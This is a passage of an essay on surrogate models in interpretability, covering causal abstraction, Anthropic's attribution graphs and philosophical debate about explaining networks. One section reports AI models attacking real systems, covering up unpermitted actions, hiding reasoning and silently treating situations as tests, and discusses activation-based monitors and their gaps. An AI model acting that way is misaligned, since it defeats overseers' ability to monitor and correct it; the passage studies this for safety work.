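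The general theory behind the test is *causal abstraction*. It treats the network and the surrogate as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules for how some depend on others. In the version that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out, researchers first choose an *alignment*. This assigns each variable of the surrogate its own group of units in the network, along with a rule for translating the units' values into the variable's values. Units that belong to no group are ignored. The surrogate *g* is then a causal abstraction of the network *f* if, for every intervention *i* that the alignment can translate,

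translation of (*f* after *i*) = *g* after the translation of *i*

Matching interventions on the surrogate and the network have matching effects. This defines mechanistic faithfulness exactly, but always relative to an alignment between the two.

A surrogate can fail because the alignment is wrong. Suppose a network has to return "true" only if two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are both 1. Geiger and colleagues describe one whose two inner units mix the inputs, as if someone had tilted the axes of a graph by 20°:

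- y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
- y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output unit undoes the mixing and checks whether the two inputs add up to exactly 2, so the network is always right. Suppose a researcher assumes that the first inner unit holds *x*₁. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping that unit should change the answer to "true". Instead, the unmixed values add up to 2.20 and the network returns "false". The surrogate has the right procedure, but the researcher has looked for *x*₁ in the wrong place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a network with perfect outputs fails the swaps under the proposed alignment. It proposes an algorithm that searches for the tilt at which the swaps work best.

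Large networks seldom match a simple surrogate exactly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), research on them aims in practice for *approximate* causal abstraction. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the surrogate return the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), for example, uses it to measure faithfulness. If the source and the base are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score reduces to ordinary fidelity. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the kind of fidelity that LIME aims for as a special case of their theory, with no intermediate steps to test.

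Like fidelity, the score depends on the cases used to measure it. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a surrogate rounds two whole numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. It turns 17 + 25 into 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The surrogate is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45% of pairs, so its average error is 4.5, but the error is zero if all the numbers tested end in 4 or less.

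Geiger, Lu and colleagues also applied the method to trained networks. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for sentences containing words like "every", "some" and "not". A network based on BERT was right in 88.5% of test cases and an older type of network in 46.3%. The researchers compared both networks with a step-by-step logical procedure for the task. Using swaps, they found that the BERT network partly followed the procedure's causal structure, but they found no such structure in the older network.

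### Anthropic's replacement models

Causal abstraction starts from a procedure a researcher already has in mind, but for most of what a language model does, nobody has a candidate procedure. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team built surrogates without one, by replacing parts of a model with more readable parts and then examining what those parts did.

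A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Each of its layers has an attention component, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes the information at each token. MLPs are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, made up of millions of units called *features*, to imitate the MLPs. Each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer, switches on if a weighted sum of what it reads is large enough, and contributes to the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. Training minimised the squared difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs, plus a penalty that kept most features off at any one time. LIME also trades fidelity against simplicity, but the transcoder's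 loss covers every layer and not only the final output.

They did this for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The table describes the largest transcoder for each.

| | Research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active at each token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error (normalised) | 11.5% | 21.7% |

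People can often tell what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it. Some features respond to a particular word, some make a particular next token more likely, and others are more abstract.

In the full *replacement model*, as Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, the transcoder's reconstructions replace every MLP's output, while the attention components stay the same. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This is far better than chance, because there are thousands of tokens to choose from. The test was also fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Still, a surrogate that gives a different answer half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. Small errors accumulate because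 each layer's errors change the next layer's input.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a *local replacement model*. They run the original on the prompt and record how far each reconstruction misses:

error term = real MLP output − reconstructed MLP output

The local replacement model adds these error terms back as constants. It also fixes the attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens each token draws on, and some scaling factors at their values in the original run. It then reproduces the original model's internal values and output exactly on that prompt.

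With those quantities fixed, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as a network of arrows called an *attribution graph*, which they use to explain how the model arrived at its output.

### How much the error terms carry

The exact match is not evidence for the account, because the error terms guarantee it. A transcoder with no features would match just as well, since the error terms would supply all of every MLP's output. So we need to know how much of each MLP's output the features supply.

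Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. The *completeness score* is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes, weighted by importance, that does not come from error terms. The stricter *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. A path that reaches an error term cannot be traced further, because the arrows into that term are unknown.

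For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence on the output came from error terms. The replacement score is lower because the unreadable share grows with each step along a path. If 80% of the input is readable at each step, 64% is readable after two steps and 51% after three. A surrogate with a separate transcoder for each layer had a similar completeness score on this prompt, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37, partly because its paths tend to be longer. Both scores vary between prompts.

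Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of arrows, too many to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. On a prompt about an acronym, the completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes, the default setting, and 0.58 with 27. Readers usually see a still simpler diagram, in which the researchers have merged features with similar roles and left out those they consider uninteresting.

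### Testing an account on the original model

Even a graph with no error terms could describe the wrong mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by intervening on the original model. A clear example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. According to the graph, one set of paths computes the last digit, using features for "ends in 6", "ends in 9" and then "6 + 9, so the sum ends in 5". Other paths estimate the sum at about 92. Together they give 95.

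If this is right, interfering with the last digit of 36 should change the last digit of the answer but leave its size roughly the same. When the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and the new last digit is what 9 + 9 would give, as though the model were adding the remaining digit to itself. But reversing "ends in 9" produced 91, when the same reasoning would predict 92. The account correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but did not reliably predict the new digit.

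These tests are less severe than they look, for reasons that Ameisen and colleagues mostly give themselves:

- Reversing a feature is almost bound to affect the features it feeds directly, because of how the graph and the intervention are constructed. Only the effects further along are a real test.
- The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect.
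- Switching a feature off was often not enough to change the answer. They had to push it to a negative multiple of its normal value.
- They kept the attention patterns fixed, so the tests leave out any effect that works through attention.

They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts, switching off each feature in the graph in turn and comparing the effects on later features with those the graph implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly.

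The most demanding test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and to the original, then compared their responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 out of a possible 1, but the squared difference between them was already about 40% of the size of the response. The gap grew considerably over further layers. A graph may therefore be a fair guide to the next step in a computation but a poor guide to effects many layers later.

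Some of the differences come from the surrogate's design. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges these repeated steps, making the graph easier to read. If the original model does carry out the repeated steps, the simpler graph omits part of its mechanism.

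### Error terms and de-idealisation

Error terms resemble de-idealisation because they put back what the surrogate left out, but they are a weak form of it, as the lending model illustrates. The linear surrogate fitted near £30,000 gives 570 points at £90,000, where the lending model gives 480. An error term of −90 makes the surrogate exact for an applicant on £90,000 but leaves its slope wrong, so at £95,000 the corrected surrogate gives 495 while the lending model still gives 480. Letting the line flatten at £60,000 corrects both the output and the slope, because the lending model itself flattens there.

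An error term only improves the fit, and McMullin distrusted corrections of that kind. It can make even a badly wrong model match the outputs, as the discrepancy can in Kennedy and O'Hagan's method.

Error terms provide information that most surrogates lack. Knoks and Raleigh objected that people who fit a surrogate do not know what it leaves out. A LIME explanation limited to a few features, for example, can omit a missed payment without indicating that anything is missing. An attribution graph uses error terms to mark whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct, so readers can see where part of the MLPs' computation is missing and how much it matters, but not what it is.

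Training a larger transcoder is closer to what McMullin had in mind. When Ameisen and colleagues went from 300,000 to 10 million features on the research model, the reconstruction error fell while the number of active features stayed about the same. Features that people could inspect now accounted for some of what had been left to the error terms. But the larger transcoders did slightly worse in the test that disturbed both models, and they made greater errors in the size of the response. So the surrogate came closer to the original's normal values without coming closer to its mechanism. The loss rewards only matching the values, and Ameisen and colleagues suggest training future surrogates directly to match the mechanism.

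### Several accounts of one network

Different surrogates may pass every intervention on the same network. Suppose a network copies *x*, *y* and *z* into three separate units and then adds all three at once. A researcher testing surrogate A can treat the first two units together as the place that holds *x* + *y*. Swapping both of them gives the source's *x* + *y* plus the base's *z*, as A predicts. If the researcher instead treats the last two units as the place that holds *y* + *z*, surrogate B passes every swap as well. Both surrogates have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, even though the network computes neither intermediate sum.

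A defender of causal abstraction could reply that A and B are both correct, because each only describes how the output depends on a group of units. The swaps support this reply, but they don't support the further claim that the network adds *x* and *y* first, which is what most readers would take A to mean. A finer test is to raise *x* by one and lower *y* by one, which should leave a group's values unchanged if it holds only the sum. The pair of units fails this test, because both of their values change.

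Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that the problem also arises in trained networks. They used small networks and simple logical tasks so that they could list every candidate explanation. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the causal-abstraction test on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different places in it. Nobody can make such a list for a large language model, so a researcher who finds one account that passes usually doesn't know how many others would.

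Transcoders have a version of this problem, because their features depend on the transcoder's size. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became narrower as the transcoder grew. Two transcoders of different sizes can therefore divide the same behaviour into different parts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that by 2024 and 2025, teams that mapped the same AI were reporting different results.

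In the earlier example of credit history and age, the rival surrogates disagreed about inputs, and one query that changed only the age could settle the matter. But rival accounts of a network's internal workings may agree on every query and every swap that anyone has thought of. The reasonable response is to claim only what those accounts share. In the three-unit network, for example, every account that passes the tests implies that raising *x* by one raises the output by one.

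### Unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate that copies a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs can still diverge from the network on new inputs. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained small language models on artificial languages of nested brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar values together. The simplified models matched the originals well on familiar data, but less well on new kinds of input, such as more deeply nested brackets. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have misjudged how the original generalised.

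Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might compute something quite different from the original model and fail on other data. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by matching the original at every layer.

This happens in one of their examples, with a prompt that safety researchers would particularly want to understand. A user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a program that searches for passwords, scrambling the capital letters to disguise the request, and the model refuses. In the attribution graph, nearly everything at the scrambled words is an error term, so nobody can trace where the refusal came from. The failure is at least obvious from the graph, whereas nothing in the age surrogate revealed its failure on the 50-year-old with no credit history.

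Attention causes a less visible failure, because the graph can look complete when it isn't. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chooses option B, 1945. The graph shows that features marking B as the correct answer led to the output "B", but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct, since that depends on attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

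### Criteria for a good explanation of a network

In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi set out what an explanation in mechanistic interpretability should be like. Their first paper on the subject gives four requirements. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the account of 36 + 59.

| Requirement | Meaning | The account of 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It is about the network itself, not the wider system that uses it | Met |
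| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist in the network | Uncertain: the features belong to the transcoder and may not match real parts of the network |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives the steps that lead from input to output, not just correlations | Met in part, with gaps at the error terms and at attention |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that a test could refute | Met: the answer 91 counted against a simple reading of it |

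They also want an explanation to match both the network's output and its intermediate values. The age surrogate would fail this requirement however high its fidelity. Surrogates A and B would both meet it on the three-unit network if researchers are free to choose the alignment.

A second paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi compares explanations by their virtues, which they collect from several traditions in the philosophy of science. Familiar ones include accuracy, simplicity and the power to unify different phenomena. Another, from the physicist David Deutsch, is being *hard to vary*, meaning that changing a detail should spoil the explanation. Error terms count against an attribution graph on this criterion, because if someone deleted a feature from the transcoder, the error terms would absorb the difference and the output would still match. Only the interventions make the account harder to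 vary.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think *compact proofs* are promising among the methods they assess. In this method, a researcher uses an explanation of a network to prove that its performance meets some minimum level. A better explanation allows a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee, which gives researchers a reason to prefer one explanation over another that has passed the same swap tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the field needs a clearer definition of simplicity.

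### Whether a second model is needed

Norton advised physicists to discard an idealising system when it added nothing to their description of the target. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata makes a comparable proposal for neural networks. Researchers turned to surrogates because they believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons wherever there is room. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that they misread the evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model used in much of the early research, were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this largely to faults in the model's architecture. Ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

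The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function (each neuron has two poles, one for positive values and one for negative). In *I Can See Everything*, a review of Cammarata's essay and the reactions to it, thezvi considers the work an important advance that is overstated in places, and warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with a much lower earlier figure.

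If Cammarata is right, researchers could describe many networks directly, with no reconstruction error and no risk that a second model uses a different mechanism. They could still be wrong about what each part does. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several features involved in addition, one of the few tasks where they could check a feature's behaviour on every possible input. For instance, they had labelled a feature for "6 + 9" as one for any sum ending in 5. Such a label is itself a small surrogate, and judging a neuron readable does not test the label.

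### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

For years, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking the networks into readable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now puts more effort into work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

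One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult to obtain. Another is that developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating such incidents need to find out quickly what was happening inside the model when it acted.

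Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved easier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to do this. The first turns a list of internal values into a passage of text, and the second is trained to recover the values from the text alone. More accurate recovery means that the text must carry more information about the values.

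As with other surrogates, a high fidelity score does not guarantee a good explanation. A passage could allow a good reconstruction and still mislead a human reader, for instance if the two copies came to use some phrase as a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, so they checked their findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the texts helped to reveal cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without saying so in its output. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the texts did better than those without.

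That benchmark judges the surrogate by its use, much as Parker recommends, and a surrogate can do well on it without describing the steps in between. Anthropic now runs monitors on its production models that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. To find out how reliable they are, researchers have to test them on models whose misbehaviour is already known, because reconstruction error doesn't measure how often a monitor misses something.

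## From the black box to the world

Suppose the bank's staff change one input at a time and find that the lending model takes points off for a short credit history. Suppose also that the model is usually right about who will default. These findings don't show why people default. People with short histories might default because they have little experience of managing debt, or because they tend to be young and to have insecure jobs. In either case, the model would predict just as well and the staff's account of it would be just as correct.

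A bank can often do without that conclusion, but scientists usually can't, because they explain a model to learn about something else. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, distinguishes the *proximate* aim of an explanation method, which is to explain some aspect of a model to somebody, from its *ultimate* aim, which depends on where people use it. In medicine, the ultimate aim may be to get patients to accept the most reliable treatment. Boge cites a conference at which the audience had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot with a 2% risk whose workings nobody knew. All but one chose the human. An explanation that changed their minds would save lives even if they had no further interest in robots. In hiring, the ultimate aim may be to make someone answerable for a rejection. In science, according to Boge, it is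 to understand the phenomenon, and the model is only a means to that.

### What a close match can lose

People accept an opaque model because it predicts better than a readable one. A surrogate should keep some of that advantage if it is to teach them something about the world that they could not have learned without the opaque model. Eshbaugh tested whether linear surrogates keep any of it, using the *linearity score*, the R² fidelity of the linear formula that best approximates the network. The score measures how nearly linear the network is, which may be quite different from how nearly linear the world is.

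Eshbaugh first generated artificial data from *y* = *x* sin(*x*) plus some noise, for *x* between −4 and 4. This curve is symmetrical about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and predicts none of the variation. The network learned the curve with an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01, so the linear surrogate clearly didn't describe the data.

A high score is more likely to mislead. In the insurance example, the linearity score was 0.92, yet the surrogate predicted people's actual costs less accurately than an ordinary linear regression did. The R² against those costs was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for the regression and 0.67 for the surrogate.

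The linear surrogate was almost certain to lose the network's gain over linear regression, because ordinary linear regression already finds the linear formula that best fits the costs. No linear surrogate can beat that formula on the data used for the fitting, and one is unlikely to beat it by much on similar new data. A surrogate decision tree can beat a tree grown directly from the data, as Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees did, because the usual algorithms seldom find the best tree.

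The further loss of 0.11 was not inevitable, and nobody could have predicted it from the fidelity score. If we measure errors in standard deviations of the costs, the network's typical error is √(1 − 0.87), or 0.36. If the network's outputs vary about as much as the costs do, the surrogate's typical distance from the network is √(1 − 0.92), or 0.28. Depending on whether these two errors cancel or reinforce each other, the surrogate's own error about the costs can range from 0.36 − 0.28 to 0.36 + 0.28, which gives an R² between 0.99 and 0.59.

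The California house prices show the same thing across groups. The network was trained on homes in the middle 80% of the income range. The errors below are root mean squared errors.

| Homes | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Poorest tenth | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Richest tenth | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

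The linearity score is about the same in the first and last rows, yet the surrogate is much worse than the network in one and better in the other. The surrogate loses less accuracy in the poorest tenth, where fidelity is lowest, than in the middle. So fidelity does not correctly rank the three groups by how much accuracy the surrogate loses. It is better to fit a simple formula for house prices or insurance costs directly to the prices or costs, and to use the surrogate for questions about the network.

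### A reliable model with a faithful explanation

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Nick Oh and Helen Jin argue that better surrogates would not solve the problem, and that even a perfect explanation of a perfect model would not be as good as an explanation of the world. Researchers establish that a model is *reliable* by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and that an explanation is *faithful* by comparing it with the model. (Oh and Jin use "faithful" for any correct account of what a model relies on or computes, including accounts of its internal circuits.) However thoroughly researchers make these comparisons, neither one tests claims about the structure of the phenomenon (its causes and mechanisms).

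They work through three cases, in which the model agrees with the world over a wider and wider range.

The easiest case to detect is a model that relies on a coincidence in its training data. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and the networks did well on X-rays kept back for testing. Maps of the most influential pixels highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. The researchers confirmed that the markers mattered by swapping them between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, which marked their X-rays differently. At new hospitals, where the coincidence no longer held, the networks lost about half their performance.

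The maps showed the markers in the same way as the cloudy patches in the lungs. To know that the patches were a sign of disease and the markers were incidental, the researchers had to know some radiology and where the images came from.

A coincidence can also hold everywhere anyone can test. Oh and Jin suggest that the way patients are positioned for the X-ray may be an example, since part of it had the same relationship with the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If the disease and the positioning go together in every available patient, a model that recognises the disease and a model that recognises the positioning make the same predictions. They also get the same validation scores, however many hospitals take part, because those scores depend only on predictions and outcomes. Adding a new hospital helps distinguish the models only if the coincidence fails there.

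A single patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy person would be enough to tell the models apart, but by assumption no such patient appears. Researchers would have to create the case by editing the disease into an image without changing the positioning, or find a ward that positions everyone identically. Editing the image requires knowing beforehand what the disease looks like, and finding the ward requires knowing where illness and positioning should no longer coincide.

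Finally, suppose that the model is right about every possible input and uses no accidental features. Take a river fed by three streams, A, B and C, where A and B join first and C joins them further down. One network predicts the flow at the mouth by adding A and B and then C. Another adds B and C and then A. Both are always right, and a faithful explanation of each gives its order of addition, but only one order matches the order in which the streams join. A hydrologist could find out which by measuring the flow between the two junctions, but not by studying the networks.

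A hydrologist who happened to have the first network, and assumed the river had the same structure, would believe something true. Oh and Jin deny that this belief would be knowledge. A hydrologist who made the same assumption about the second network would have equally good evidence of reliability and faithfulness but would believe something false, so the first hydrologist was merely lucky.

One reply is to build the structure in from the start, by allowing only networks that add the streams in the order in which they join. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation would then describe the river correctly, but point out that the structure came from the modeller rather than being discovered by the network. The protein-folding system AlphaFold2 is a real example of such a constraint. Kieval notes in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that its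 designers made its estimates of the distances between amino acids respect the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. If an explanation method later found that AlphaFold2 obeys this rule, it would have discovered nothing about proteins. A constraint also fixes only what it specifies, leaving finer details of how the network works unconstrained.

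Oh and Jin's argument is sound, but it concerns what reliability and faithfulness can justify *on their own*, and scientists always have background knowledge as well. If hydrologists already know that most coincidental patterns don't hold from one river to the next, a model that succeeds on fifty rivers is more likely to have captured something real, and a faithful account of the model becomes some evidence about rivers. Oh and Jin would answer that the knowledge about coincidences came from outside, but any ordinary scientific model also depends on outside knowledge, as Boge and Mosig (2025) point out in *Put it to the Test*. The practical difference is that a physicist writes much of that knowledge into the equations, where others can see and dispute it, while someone who trains a general-purpose network may have built in very little.

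### When reliability is enough

Some purposes don't require knowledge of the structure. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that extensive testing, cross-validation and robustness checks may justify trust in a model's results, even if its workings stay hidden. Oh and Jin agree about predictions. If a network has correctly forecast floods for years, a town can reasonably act on its next forecast. Oh and Jin disagree with Durán's reliabilism only when someone infers a mechanism from the forecast.

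The history of scurvy suggests why the mechanism often matters even to people who only want results. In an eighteenth-century trial, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. Boge and Mosig recount that the remedy kept failing, for no apparent reason, for more than a century. Suppliers had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. "Lemons prevent scurvy" was a reliable rule in the conditions Lind had tested, but nobody could tell from it which changes would ruin the remedy. That became clear only after chemists identified vitamin C.

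### How things are and how they might be

Oh and Jin distinguish two conclusions that a scientist might draw from a faithful explanation of a reliable model. On the *strong* reading, the phenomenon works through the feature that the model relies on. On the *weak* reading, it may do so, and the feature is worth investigating. They reject the strong reading unless the scientist has evidence from elsewhere. They think the weak reading needs outside support too, because a model's features include accidental correlates of the phenomenon as well as real causes, and the explanation doesn't show which are which. To count as a serious candidate, a feature has to fit existing theory, agree with evidence from better-understood systems or at least be testable.

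The last of these conditions is easy to meet, so the weak reading holds in most cases. But this means little by itself, since a random list of features would also contain testable hypotheses. Explanation methods would be valuable if they had a better success rate than the alternatives, which researchers could measure by counting how many of the suggested features turn out to be real.

Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* applies to machine learning an idea that the philosopher William Dray wrote about in 1957, that of explaining how something could possibly happen. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity or opacity. Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, for instance, needs support from evidence about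 how real people choose where to live, but it makes no difference how a programmer implements the moves. By the same reasoning, a medical network whose workings are obscure could still help doctors understand a disease if independent research confirmed that the features it picks out are connected with the disease.

Boge and Mosig object that good evidence for a model does not always make it explanatory. AlphaFold2 is closely tied to the evidence, since it learned from about 170,000 known protein structures and predicts new ones very well, but it does not explain why proteins fold as they do. Boge and Mosig follow Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, who accept that such a model can improve someone's general grasp of a subject but deny that it can explain why things happen in it.

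Sullivan can reasonably answer that the evidence for AlphaFold2 connects its *outputs* with the shapes of proteins but doesn't connect anything inside it with the process of folding, so the link uncertainty about that process is still high. Read this way, her view is close to that of Oh and Jin, and Boge and Mosig say they largely agree with her if she means a model combined with methods for explaining it. But opacity then matters more than her slogan suggests, because nobody can gather evidence about whether the features a network uses matter in the world until someone has found out what those features are.

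In 2023 Sullivan compared machine-learning models with toy models such as Schelling's. Both are very unlike their targets but can still represent them if users have a suitable key for turning facts about the model into claims about the world. Nguyen and Frigg describe this kind of key. A surrogate would need two of them, one leading from the surrogate to the network and another from the network to the phenomenon.

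Kieval replies that scientists who use general-purpose networks have no second key. Economists who use a toy model decide which parts of it stand for what and then reason about those parts, whereas people who use a network run it and read off the prediction. Kieval thinks that methods for explaining the network afterwards do not supply this key, because they explain the network, not the world. Kieval makes a partial exception for networks such as AlphaFold2, whose design reflects knowledge of the subject and so gives scientists some reason, though not a conclusive one, to expect the network to have learned something real. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, also questions Sullivan's comparison and treats the networks as phenomenological models, which describe regularities in the data without giving a mechanism.

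The comparison with toy models favours Kieval in one respect. Schelling chose the rule that his agents follow, so everyone knew from the start which hypothesis the checkerboard illustrated. With a network, the hypothesis has to come from an explanation method, and the method may get it wrong.

### Putting an explanation to the test

Boge describes two ways that explaining a model can lead to understanding a phenomenon. The explanation may draw attention to something scientists had overlooked and can then study for themselves. Or it may show them which variables they need to build a second, explanatory model that matches the opaque model's predictions. Some physicists do this by searching for a short formula that reproduces what a network has learned, though so far mostly on data they already understood well.

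Either way, the result is a hypothesis, and Boge and Mosig insist that scientists treat it like any other. It has to make predictions that could turn out false, preferably ones that rival hypotheses contradict. Otherwise it is like the stories some biologists used to tell about why every trait an animal has is useful, which nobody could refute because the biologists could always tell another one.

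An explanation that merely agrees with existing knowledge does not pass this test. Boge and Mosig discuss a network that recognises tumours with a particular defect in DNA repair, which affects whether immune therapy is likely to work. The network's heatmaps highlighted mucus-rich regions, which researchers already knew were connected with the defect. This agreement was reassuring about the network but added no evidence about tumours, because the researchers had used the known mechanism to interpret the heatmaps.

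Boge and Mosig's best example comes from pharmacology. Some drug molecules act on two proteins in the body, which can be useful or harmful, and chemists would like to know why. Christian Feldmann and Jürgen Bajorath first trained classifiers to recognise such dual-target molecules for one pair of proteins, then tested them on other pairs, where the classifiers usually did no better than guessing. This suggested that if structural features were responsible for the dual activity, they had to be specific to each pair.

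In a second 2021 study, Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests on individual pairs of proteins and explained them with Shapley values, the weights of a particular kind of linear surrogate. They selected the features that contributed most to each "dual-target" prediction, ranked them by how often they recurred and marked them on diagrams of the molecules. In two quite different molecules, the marked atoms formed the structure of caffeine. A few molecules in the data contained this structure but acted on only one of the two proteins, and the forests misclassified almost all of them.

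Those mistakes are good evidence that the forests relied on caffeine. They are also a reason for caution in using the forests to draw conclusions about the world, because in these cases caffeine was present but the expected effect was absent, or nobody had looked for it properly.

The next step was to find out whether the caffeine structure affected a molecule's activity on the proteins as well as the forests' predictions. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature rather than running a new experiment. They found a 2008 study, by other researchers, of molecules built around caffeine that acted on both the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. These molecules were clearly different from the ones in the forests' data.

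This provided a finding about new molecules that did not depend on a forest's predictions, which neither the forests nor the Shapley values could provide. The finding counts against the possibility that caffeine just happened to be common among the dual-target molecules in one dataset. Boge and Mosig go further, saying that a connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left.

A formula that they take from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach shows how much the 2008 result can establish. The power of a hypothesis *H* to explain some evidence *E* is

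[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

where P(H | E) is the probability of *H* given *E*. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that *H* is irrelevant to *E*. Let *H* be "caffeine causes the dual action" and *E* be "new molecules with caffeine also act on both proteins". Suppose that *E* has a 90% chance of occurring if *H* is true and a 10% chance if caffeine was an accident of the dataset, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Then *H* has a probability of 0.9 if *E* occurs and 0.1 if it doesn't, and its explanatory power is 0.8.

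Instead of an accident, the rival hypothesis could be that some other group of atoms, which usually accompanies caffeine, causes the dual action. If this rival also gives *E* a 90% chance, *H* has a probability of 0.5 whether or not *E* occurs, so its explanatory power is 0. The 2008 study is strong evidence against the first rival but no evidence against the second. The X-ray patients' positioning raised the same problem.

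Boge and Mosig describe experiments that would test the second rival. Chemists could alter the caffeine part of a molecule, if the chemistry allows it, and check whether the molecule still acts on both proteins. More realistically, they could collect varied groups of molecules with and without caffeine and compare how many in each group have the dual action. The variety matters because it separates caffeine from the atoms that usually come with it.
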